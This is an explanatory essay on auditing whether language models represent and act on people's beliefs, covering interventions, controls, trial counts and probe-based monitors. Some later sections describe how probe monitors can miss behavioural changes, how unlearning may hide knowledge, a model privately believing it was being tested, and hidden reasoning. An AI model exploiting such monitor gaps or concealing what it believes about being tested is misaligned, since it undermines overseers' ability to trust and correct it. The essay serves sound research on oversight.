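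In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and predicts "great" or "terrible". The table compares a trained direction with a swap of the whole state at the same place. Each number is an effect, given as a percentage of the effect of replacing the entire review. The last row comes from a second template, about a doctor.

| Place | Trained direction | Whole state |
|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 31% | 50% |
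| "cherished", layer 10 | 86% | 10% |
| Last position, final layer | 298% | 100% |
| "very", layer 12 | 49% | At most 4% |

The trained direction can therefore make a word appear to matter when swapping the whole state at that word has almost no effect. In six small models, swapping the whole state had no reliable effect at 4,630 places, but trained directions had a reliable effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole-state swap.

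They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to that of every trained direction. If the whole-state effect at a location is near zero, they recommend not treating a direction there as evidence that the model uses that location. A direction can still be useful when its effect exceeds the whole-state effect. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%), but most of its effect was present without any training.

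In this comparison, the whole state in a story about Noor may contain both her belief and the real contents of the pitcher, which can push the answer in opposite directions. The donor should therefore differ from the recipient in Noor's belief but match it as closely as possible in everything else that affects the answer. Whole-vector swaps like those by Prakash and colleagues avoid the problem of trained directions.

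### Maps that can fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned rotation in distributed alignment search with an arbitrary reversible function, called an alignment map. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map matches the two. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations.

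A flexible enough map can itself identify each of Noor's stories from its activation, compute what she believes and put the result in one coordinate. When researchers swap that coordinate, the reverse map can return an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The swap then succeeds every time, even if the network has no representation of her belief.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. On the task with Mary and John, their maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The maps also succeeded in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may be informative about the model. But there is no agreed way to decide when a map is too complex.

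Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this result, since a linear map can't carry out an arbitrary computation. But the researcher must then assume that the model stores beliefs linearly, and will miss them if it doesn't. Linear methods can also still give false positives. The subspace illusion involves only a linear direction, and Arora and colleagues, whom Tanyel and Ayvaz quote, found that distributed alignment search has effects even in newly initialised models.

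Testing on new stories rules out a map that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned to solve the task, because that map will also solve it for new stories of the same kind. Stories with a different structure are a harder test.

Removing the direction from ordinary runs, as Steele and colleagues did with their router, is a better check because it involves no donor, but it can still mislead. In Noor's example, removing the component along (1, 1)/√2 turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). This raises the score by 1.5, which would flip an answer whose score was −1, although the model uses neither number. Replacing the whole pair with its average, (0, 0), would correctly have no effect. Another control is to repeat the entire search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is not evidence of anything the model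 has learned.

### Activations the model never produces

The pair (0, 1) in Noor's example never occurs on a normal input, because *c* is always 0. The model's response to it shows what later layers could do, rather than what they normally do. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues (2026) show that interventions can activate hidden pathways by pushing activations outside their usual range. A new combination of numbers can have this effect even when each number is within its usual range.

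Steering makes a false result more likely because the researcher chooses the strength and can set it too high. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tested vectors that make Llama-3.1-8B answer as a particular persona, such as a narcissist. The probability of an answer that fits the persona rose roughly in proportion to the vector's strength between −1 and 1, then levelled off. At much larger strengths the pattern broke down, which the researchers attribute to activations outside the region where the model's tendency towards the persona is defined.

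A researcher can guard against this by measuring how much activations vary along the belief direction in real stories and keeping the edit within that range. If they vary from −1 to +1, an edit that changes the answer only at +8 is poor evidence about normal processing. Reporting the effect at several strengths also helps, because a gradual change in the predicted direction is more convincing than a sudden one at the highest setting. Asking the model questions unrelated to Noor can show whether the edit has damaged it in general.

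A control direction also has to disturb the model as much as the real one does. For steering, matching the lengths of the two directions is a reasonable rule, because the researcher then adds the same amount in both cases. For erasure, matching lengths is not enough, because a random direction in a space of 4,000 dimensions carries on average only 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A belief direction may carry far more, and removing it could do more damage for that reason alone.

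Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in a study of spatial reasoning, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They removed a direction that separates text from images in models trained on both, then gave the models text-only tasks. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a navigation puzzle but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. As a control, they removed other directions that carry as much of the activation as the text-image direction. In the layers where they made this comparison, removing the text-image direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 15.2 points more than on logical ones, while removing the matched directions produced no such difference (−1.9 points, plus or minus 3.6). When they had to choose the strength of the edit, they did so using half of the items and confirmed the effect on the other half.

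### The wrong place or the wrong direction

An edit can fail because the researcher makes it at too early or too late a layer, or at the wrong word. Wu and colleagues trained a single direction to find the signal about name order in GPT-2. Swapping that signal at the last word produced the predicted name in about 70% of cases after layer 8, but in only about 11% one layer earlier. When they trained a direction across the 16 words before the last one, the swap worked in 3% of cases. The persona vectors also typically worked in only one or a few layers.

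An intervention can also miss an effect if the model is moving information from one part of the prompt to another at the layers being tested. In the restaurant stories, a researcher who swapped activations at layers 24 to 31 for only the visibility sentences or only the question would have wrongly concluded that the model ignores who can see whom.

Researchers can address this by trying every layer and the main word positions, starting with whole-state swaps to find where any edit could work. Because a wide search will produce some successes by chance, they should choose the layer and position using one set of stories and test them on another.

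The information may also be spread over many components. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and none of them ever changed the answer to the predicted name. The two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time, and the effect became strong only when many heads were combined. The zeros for single heads are partly due to the measure, because counting changed answers misses heads that shift the logit difference too little to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference for this reason.

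Interventions on a single direction can also fail because the model encodes the belief nonlinearly. Suppose a model stores Noor's belief in two numbers, *p* and *q*, each +1 or −1. They have the same sign when she believes oat and opposite signs when she believes almond. If each combination is equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) for both beliefs. The difference between the averages is therefore zero, so steering with it has no effect and erasure by mean projection removes nothing. Replacing both numbers with values from a run where she holds the other belief would still change the answer. When swapping the whole state works but every single direction fails, such a code is one possible explanation.

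An intervention can also give a false null result if the researcher uses the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, the direction that Zhang and colleagues built in their usual way had no selective effect. Another direction, which they built from complete sequences of text and image tokens, reduced performance on spatial tasks by 33.2 points more than on logical ones.

### Backup components

A model can also compensate for an ablation. According to Makelov and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when researchers disable a component, later components that are normally inactive can take over. The original study of the Mary and John task found that GPT-2 has a group of backup heads that behave somewhat like the main name-copying heads.

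Suppose one head adds 3 to the score for oat in the story where Noor misses the swap. A later head adds nothing while the first is active but adds 2.5 when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head therefore lowers the score by only 0.5, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first head hardly matters.

A backup head may show no sign of its role until another component fails. Redundant copies, by contrast, also contribute to ordinary runs, and a researcher can find them by examining those runs. In Emu3, for example, Zhang and colleagues found two separate groups of layers where removing their direction lowered accuracy on much the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two patterns. They suggest that the model keeps two copies of the spatial information.

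To detect backups, the researcher can record the later components' values in the ordinary run and hold them there during the ablation. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 3 points. The researcher can also disable the suspected backup along with the original component. Disabling the backup alone would change nothing, so a large effect that appears only when both are disabled is the characteristic sign of a backup.

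### When the model writes the answer down

Reasoning models can also get around an edit by writing information down and reading it again. Suppose a researcher erases Noor's belief from the activations at the words of the story. While reasoning, the model may still infer from the words "does not see" that she missed the swap, and write "Noor still thinks it is oat milk". It can then get her belief from that sentence and still answer correctly, even though it may depend completely on the information the researcher tried to erase.

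The simplest check is to see whether the model's written reasoning states the erased fact. The researcher can also extend the erasure to every word the model generates, or compare the edited and unedited models using the same fixed reasoning text, which doesn't mention the character's belief. Asking for an immediate answer prevents the model from recovering the fact in its written reasoning, but it also changes the task, since the model may solve the problem differently without that reasoning.

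Steering can give a false positive. An edit may change one sentence of the model's reasoning, and that sentence may then determine the answer. The edit does affect the answer in this case, but that doesn't show that later layers use the edited direction when the model produces the final word. Keeping the reasoning text fixed separates the edit's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text.

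### A null result from a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* shows that text can strongly control a model even when edits to its activations do little. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its beliefs are about its own position, the key and the door, not other minds. Before the agent began to reason, probes predicted with 100% accuracy whether it held the key.

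The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning, forced it to choose a move, and tried to change that choice by editing activations at up to 12 of the most recent tokens. In separate experiments, they edited the text.

| Intervention | Cases in which the agent chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of equal length | 3.6% |
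| Swap a few dimensions from another decision | 0% |
| Swap the whole state of the last 12 tokens | 20.8% |
| Replace the reasoning with a late excerpt from another decision | 68.9% |
| Add a sentence recommending the second choice | 62.5% to 100% |

The result in the last row depends on the agent's confidence. The added sentence always succeeded when the agent gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, but it succeeded in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

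The experiment doesn't show that the agent ignores the information in its activations and follows only the text, and the researchers don't conclude that it does. At the edited words, they could decode well only how settled the agent was on a move, not which move it preferred or what it believed about the grid. The model could use an accurate signal for "nearly decided" even if editing that signal couldn't change its move from "left" to "right". Part of the signal also reflected how far the reasoning had got, since a baseline given the reasoning's length achieved a correlation of 0.644, compared with 0.771 for the probe.

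The location of the edit also limited its effect. The agent typically reasoned for well over a thousand tokens, and the edit changed only the last 12, so later computation could still use all the earlier ones. Even replacing the entire state at those 12 tokens produced the intended move in only about a fifth of cases. This suggests that they carry some of the information that determines the move, but that much of it lies elsewhere. The text experiments are not a fair comparison because they changed far more of the model's input. The added sentence also stated which move was correct, and a model may follow such a recommendation without changing any belief about the grid.

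Without a steering direction known to work in this model, the researchers also couldn't tell whether they got 3.6% because the model doesn't use the chosen direction or because the method fails at that layer and strength. The persona study had a similar problem with another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, in which steering had no clear effect. Its possible explanations included that the model represents the concept nonlinearly, that the steering vector was poor, and that the model lacks the concept.

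A positive control would help distinguish cases where the method failed from cases where the model doesn't use the belief representation. Before trying to edit Noor's belief, a researcher could steer towards the word "oat" at the same layer and with the same strength. If this doesn't change the answer, a null result for the belief direction means little. The null result is much more informative if steering towards "oat" changes the answer in 80% of stories and the belief direction changes it in 3%. A closer control would be another fact from the same story that the model has to combine with other information, such as which milk the customer ordered. Researchers would first need to find a direction that reliably changes the model's answers about the order.

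Testing too few stories can miss a real effect. If an edit never flips the answer in 24 stories, its true success rate could still be as high as 12%, because an edit with that rate would fail in all 24 about 5% of the time. With no flips in 300 stories, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

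## What may an auditor conclude from each outcome?

An auditor can rarely prove that a model does or doesn't use its representations of people's beliefs. But each outcome of these experiments rules out some explanations, and how much that helps depends on what the auditor needs to know.

In an absence check, the auditor tests whether a model that should lack knowledge of minds has it anyway and uses it. A developer might leave social text out of the training data, or train the knowledge away, because a system that can't work out what people believe would be less able to deceive them. In a monitor check, the auditor tests whether a developer's existing probe reads the information that drives the model's behaviour. The probe should give a warning in certain cases, such as when the model represents a user as misinformed.

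The same result can be reassuring in an absence check and worrying in a monitor check, or the reverse, because the serious mistake is different in each. In an absence check it is missing knowledge that the model has, and in a monitor check it is trusting a probe that tracks something irrelevant.

| Outcome | Strongest conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the belief, but changing it has no effect | This edit, at this place, rarely or never changes the answer | Whether the model uses the belief elsewhere or in another form |
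| Steering works but erasure doesn't | Later layers can respond to the direction, but the answer doesn't depend on it alone | Whether the model has a second copy or never uses the direction |
| Erasure lowers accuracy, and so do control directions | Edits of this size damage the answers | Whether the model uses the belief |
| False-belief accuracy rises as true-belief accuracy falls | The edit makes the model favour one state of the world | Whether what the character saw affects the answer |
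| A swap produces the predicted new answer | Later layers use something in the copied activation to select the answer | Whether it is specific to minds and works in other stories |
| The probe fails but the model answers correctly | The model can do this task | Whether it tracks beliefs or takes a shortcut |
| The probe fails and the model answers wrongly | These prompts and probes reveal no ability | Whether the ability is hidden |

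### When an edit changes nothing, or too much

If changing a decodable belief has no effect, the auditor has to ask how often the method would have worked had the model used the belief. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the model uses Noor's belief and that it doesn't. If the method detects used information 80% of the time, and never has an effect otherwise, a null result lowers the probability that the model uses her belief from 50% to 17%:

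0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

If the method detects used information only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 47%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. The auditor needs positive controls to estimate the detection rate. One success shows that the method can work in this model, and controls on ten different variables would give a rough idea of how often it works.

In an absence check, even a null result with a good positive control applies only to the edited direction and location, because a copy of the representation elsewhere in the model could preserve the ability. The same result is stronger evidence in a monitor check, where the developer relies on one probe at one layer.

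When steering changes the answer but erasure doesn't, the model may have a second copy of the belief, or it may never use the direction. Swapping the whole activation at the same place can help tell these apart. If the swap changes the answer as predicted, the auditor should look for copies. If it has no effect, the steering result is probably artificial, unless a copy at another word is enough to preserve the answer.

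Damage from erasing the belief is uninformative if erasing control directions does as much damage. Sometimes the two are bound to match because both erasures reduce accuracy to near chance. For example, erasing the belief might lower accuracy on two-option questions from 90% to 52%, and erasing control directions might lower it to 53%, when guessing would score about 50%. The auditor should then remove fewer directions, or only part of each, until erasing the controls lowers accuracy by only a point or two, and compare again. If erasing the belief now lowers accuracy by 15 points more than erasing the controls does, the model probably uses something along the belief directions, although it could be something that merely correlates with belief.

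### A third change to the milk

When false-belief accuracy rises and true-belief accuracy falls, the edit may only be pushing answers towards the original state of the world. A story with two swaps can test this. Noor fills the pitcher with oat milk, watches a coworker replace it with almond milk, and then misses the swap back to oat. She believes the pitcher holds almond milk, but oat is both the original milk and the current one. An edit that favours either the original or the current state will lower accuracy on this story. An edit that favours whichever milk is not in the pitcher would raise it, so the auditor also needs a version in which Noor sees both swaps, where that edit would lower accuracy. Better tracking of what Noor saw should raise accuracy on both versions, or at least not lower it on either.

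### A predicted answer that is wrong for both stories

A swap that produces a new, predicted answer is the most informative of the seven outcomes if the story offers several wrong answers. A disrupted model that picks at random among three wrong answers, with equal probability, would match five predictions in a row in only one of 243 experiments on average.

This outcome is enough to fail an absence check on the ability to answer such questions, because the model has a working procedure for them, even if that procedure also handles photographs and code. In a monitor check, the auditor must also show that the probe reads the part of the activation responsible for the effect. To do this, the auditor swaps only the component along the probe's direction and compares the effect with that of swapping the whole activation.

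### When the probe finds nothing

If a probe fails to decode beliefs, that can't outweigh the model's correct answers, because the auditor may have probed the wrong words or used the wrong kind of probe. But the model may also be taking a shortcut, which the auditor can check for without access to its activations.

Steele and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model stories about what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour and copying it was enough, but 28% when the story mentioned two. In simpler stories, where an observer sees only one of two painters, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%. But its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter she saw acted first or last, which suggests it was partly repeating the last colour mentioned.

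When the probe and the answers both fail, the knowledge could still be hidden in the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied open models after unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget certain material, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Knowledge of minds may behave differently, but an auditor should not assume that it does.

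The prompt may also cause a failure, because base models may need a few solved examples to show what they can do. An absence check should therefore include solved examples, followed by a short round of training on false-belief stories. If a few dozen stories bring the model to an ordinary model's level, while a comparable model that never had the knowledge needs thousands, the model probably had the knowledge before this training.

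### How many trials are enough?

If an edit's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 80 trials without a flipped answer, *p* is 3.7%. This is a one-sided limit, and the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would be 4.5%. To get the one-sided limit below a given rate, an auditor needs at least this many trials without a flip:

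| Rate to rule out | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation gives a lower bound when every test case succeeds. The router that Steele and colleagues trained changed the answer in all 90 test cases. If the cases are independent, its true success rate on such cases is at least 96.7% at 95% confidence.

The trials may not be independent, because stories from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* stories per template and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* trials are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If an auditor builds 80 stories from four templates and the correlation is 0.2, the 80 trials are equivalent to about 17, and the upper limit on the flip rate when no answers flip rises from 3.7% to about 16%. In that case the auditor can't estimate the correlation from flips, but can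 estimate it from the logit differences. Adding templates will usually help more than adding names and colours.

An auditor who counts only flipped answers will also miss small effects. If the change in logit difference has a standard deviation of 1 across 80 independent stories, the auditor can estimate the average change to within about ±0.22. A result of 0.0 ± 0.22 is much more informative than "no flips", especially for a model that is very confident in its answers.

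Comparisons with controls need more trials than auditors might expect. Suppose the belief direction flips 12 of 80 answers and a control direction flips four of another 80. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. An auditor would need about 140 stories for each direction to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true flip rates of 15% and 5%. Testing both directions on the same stories usually reduces that number.

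A single random direction may have an unusually weak or strong effect. If the belief direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect when compared with 19 of them, and a 1 in 100 chance when compared with 99. These odds hold only if every direction gets the same search over layers and strengths.

### A minimal order of tests

The cheapest tests come first, because their results determine which of the later ones are worth running:

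1. Test the answers alone, on paired stories that vary the order of events, the wording and the number of swaps. Include solved examples in some prompts.
2. Write down the predicted answer for each planned edit, along with the result that would count as a failure. Set aside a group of templates for the final test.
3. Edit a variable that the model certainly uses. If this fails, fix the method before editing any belief.
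4. Swap whole activations at each layer and at the main word positions, to find where information about the belief can change the answer.
5. At those places, swap or steer along narrower directions, including the probe's own, and compare them with control directions.
6. Erase the belief there and in later layers, and check with new probes that it is gone.
7. Repeat the successful edits on the templates set aside in the second step, then on photographs, signs and code, and on questions about what a character will do.

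An absence check can stop after the first step if the model answers correctly and no shortcut explains its answers, because the model then has the ability. The later steps matter when the model fails or the developer wants to know what to remove. A monitor check needs all seven steps, because correct answers are no evidence of what the probe detects.

The auditor should demand the number of stories and templates, and how many stories the model got right in both versions, in only one, and in neither. For each edit, the developer should report the average change in the logit difference, the share of answers that moved to the predicted one, and the share that moved to any other answer. The report should list every layer, position and strength tried, including the failures, and give the effect of the whole-activation swap alongside the effect of each trained direction. The auditor also needs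 the prompts and code to repeat the work. Barez and colleagues note that recent interpretability work calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. Writing down a prediction in advance makes a claim much easier to falsify.

The developer should also show that the model still works after the edits. In their study of a truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer was still "True" or "False". They also found that their most important set of edits removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average and had little effect on the next-word probabilities. The check on the answers is weak by itself, because a model that answered "False" to every question would pass it. Testing the model on a few unrelated questions with known answers would reveal this failure.

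### What a monitor has to read

A probe can be a useful monitor even if the information it reads doesn't cause the behaviour, but the correlation between the two may break. If the model doesn't use that information, further training could remove it without hurting the model's performance, and the behaviour would continue undetected by the probe. If the behaviour depends on the information, removing the information would disrupt the behaviour too.

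A monitor check should record both the probe's reading and the model's answers after every edit. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that mattered to both the probe and the model, the probe's reading shifted by only 5%, compared with 24% when they removed features that mattered mainly to the probe. An operator watching that probe would have seen little change in the case where the model's behaviour changed most.

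This result gives the auditor a reason to look for edits, prompts or further training that change the model's behaviour but leave the probe's reading almost the same. Each one found is a way for the monitor to fail, and finding none after a thorough search is better evidence for the monitor than high accuracy on the data used to build it. The result alone doesn't prove that the probe would miss a real change in behaviour, since nobody removes features from a deployed model in this way.

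### Would leaving out social data work?

The finding that much of the machinery is not specific to minds raises a problem for absence checks. If the attention heads that track outdated copies in code also help answer questions about false beliefs, a model might develop them from code alone. Leaving novels, conversations and other social text out of the training data might then not remove the capacity. This is an inference, not an experimental result.

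The evidence for it is indirect. Sahin and colleagues studied a model trained on both code and social text, so its heads could have developed from stories and later proved useful for code. The overlap was also partial. A model trained without social text might also never learn that people usually know about the events they see but not the ones they miss.

That rule is short, however, and a user could state it in the prompt. A model that already keeps outdated copies separate from current ones could then treat Noor's belief as another outdated copy. An auditor should therefore test a model trained without social data both with and without an explanation of how seeing leads to knowing. If the explanation alone brings the model close to an ordinary model's accuracy, filtering the data removed a fact about people but left the mechanism that uses it.

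Removing the machinery as well would probably make the model worse at tracking variables, file versions and anything else that goes out of date. One could settle the matter by training two models on the same code, adding social text for only one of them, and comparing how many examples each needs to learn false-belief stories.

### When does a state count as a belief?

A state that drives the answers may still not qualify as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. The conditions concern what a model itself takes to be true, so applying them to what a model thinks Noor believes extends the proposal.

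| Condition | For the model's own beliefs | Extended to Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true where the model should know the answer | The readings match what Noor would believe, even if she is wrong |
| Coherence | Related and reworded sentences get consistent readings | "Noor thinks it is oat" and "Noor doesn't think it is oat" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | The same method works for milk, trucks and hair colours |
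| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to say | Changing the state changes the answers that depend on her belief |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. In earlier work, they tested probes that read truth from a model's activations with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because the auditor doesn't need to know the right answers, but many properties other than truth are equally coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

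Interventions directly test whether a model uses a representation. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence it uses the representation. They also warn that the right prediction about the model's output depends on its goal. A deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will say different things.

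An auditor can also use interventions to test part of coherence and uniformity. If an edit makes the model represent Noor as believing the pitcher holds almond milk, the model should also deny that she thinks it holds oat milk, and predict that she will fetch another carton for the customer. If only the answer to the trained question changes, the edit has probably affected that answer rather than the model's representation of her belief. Trying the same direction on stories about trucks and library books tests uniformity. None of this tests accuracy, which requires comparing the readings with the correct labels on new stories.

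Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether their router meets these conditions. An auditor can usually do the same, because a state that lets a model predict and exploit what people don't know is a concern whether or not it counts as a belief.

### From answers to actions

Almost all the experiments measure a choice between a few words, such as "oat" and "almond". A model that correctly says what Noor believes may still fail to use that information when it acts, and a harmful model would act without first being asked what anyone believes.

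In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested how agents act in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent, the subject, knew which box held the reward and had to help or mislead the other agent, the participant. Over ten rounds, the agents moved, turned and showed facial expressions, and they spoke in three rounds. The box nearer to the participant at the end counted as its choice.

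The researchers set the subject either to ignore what the participant believed or to model and influence it. In the competitive game, a subject that ignores the participant's beliefs should walk straight to the reward and reveal where it is, while one that models them should lure the participant to the empty box. A pair of agents that behaves the same way under both settings therefore can't score well on both.

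Each of 13 models completed 200 trials, and 11 of the models process both images and text. None of the 11 both sent clear signals and responded to them. One model, internvl-14b, moved and looked clearly towards the reward in cooperative games, but participants' choices were almost unrelated to its signals. Other models mostly chose the same box wherever the reward was. Only PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built module for representing beliefs, did well throughout. On a scale from −1 to 1, its participants scored 0.90 for following the subject's signals when the subject wasn't modelling the participants, and −0.44 in the deceptive setting.

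The paper's main measures score only behaviour, although its title suggests that the models formed the right beliefs and failed to act on them. The researchers can't tell a failure to infer the other agent's belief from a failure to use it without asking the same model, in the same trial, what that agent believes. Three models also had more basic trouble, with the participant ending more than half the trials without a choice. The study included no human players, and it tested no language models above 15 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the strongest current systems.

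An auditor could test more directly whether an internal state affects what the model does. Suppose the model is an assistant that can message Noor before she serves the drink. In the false-belief story, a helpful assistant should warn her about the swap. If editing the model's representation of her belief stops it from sending the warning, but the same edit doesn't affect messages about the size of the cup, the auditor has evidence that the representation drives the model's actions as well as its answers to questions about her.

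### Closed models and reasoning models

Outside researchers can run these interventions only on models with public weights. With closed models, they can change the input and observe the answer. In one test, Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini what a character believed about an object's colour, and then that someone had repainted it. The model gave the new colour as her belief in 91% of cases when she saw the repainting, and the old colour in 84% of cases when she didn't. The model's answers therefore depend on what the character saw, but the test can't show which internal state is responsible.

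Developers can look inside their own closed models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

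Such a description is a kind of decoding, so it calls for the same caution as a probe. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, and even a faithful one may mention information that has no effect on the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. An outside auditor of a closed model should ask to see the results of such checks, or to choose some of the test cases.

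Reasoning models make internal tests more necessary. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work out what a user believes without writing it down, a transcript that doesn't mention the belief is weak evidence in an absence check. The auditor should test the model both with and without written reasoning.

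Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons include the declining value of written reasoning and recent incidents of unwanted behaviour. Tools that translate activations into text now support Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor who gets a favourable reading from such a tool should therefore still ask for behavioural tests, and for an intervention if the conclusion depends on which information the model uses.
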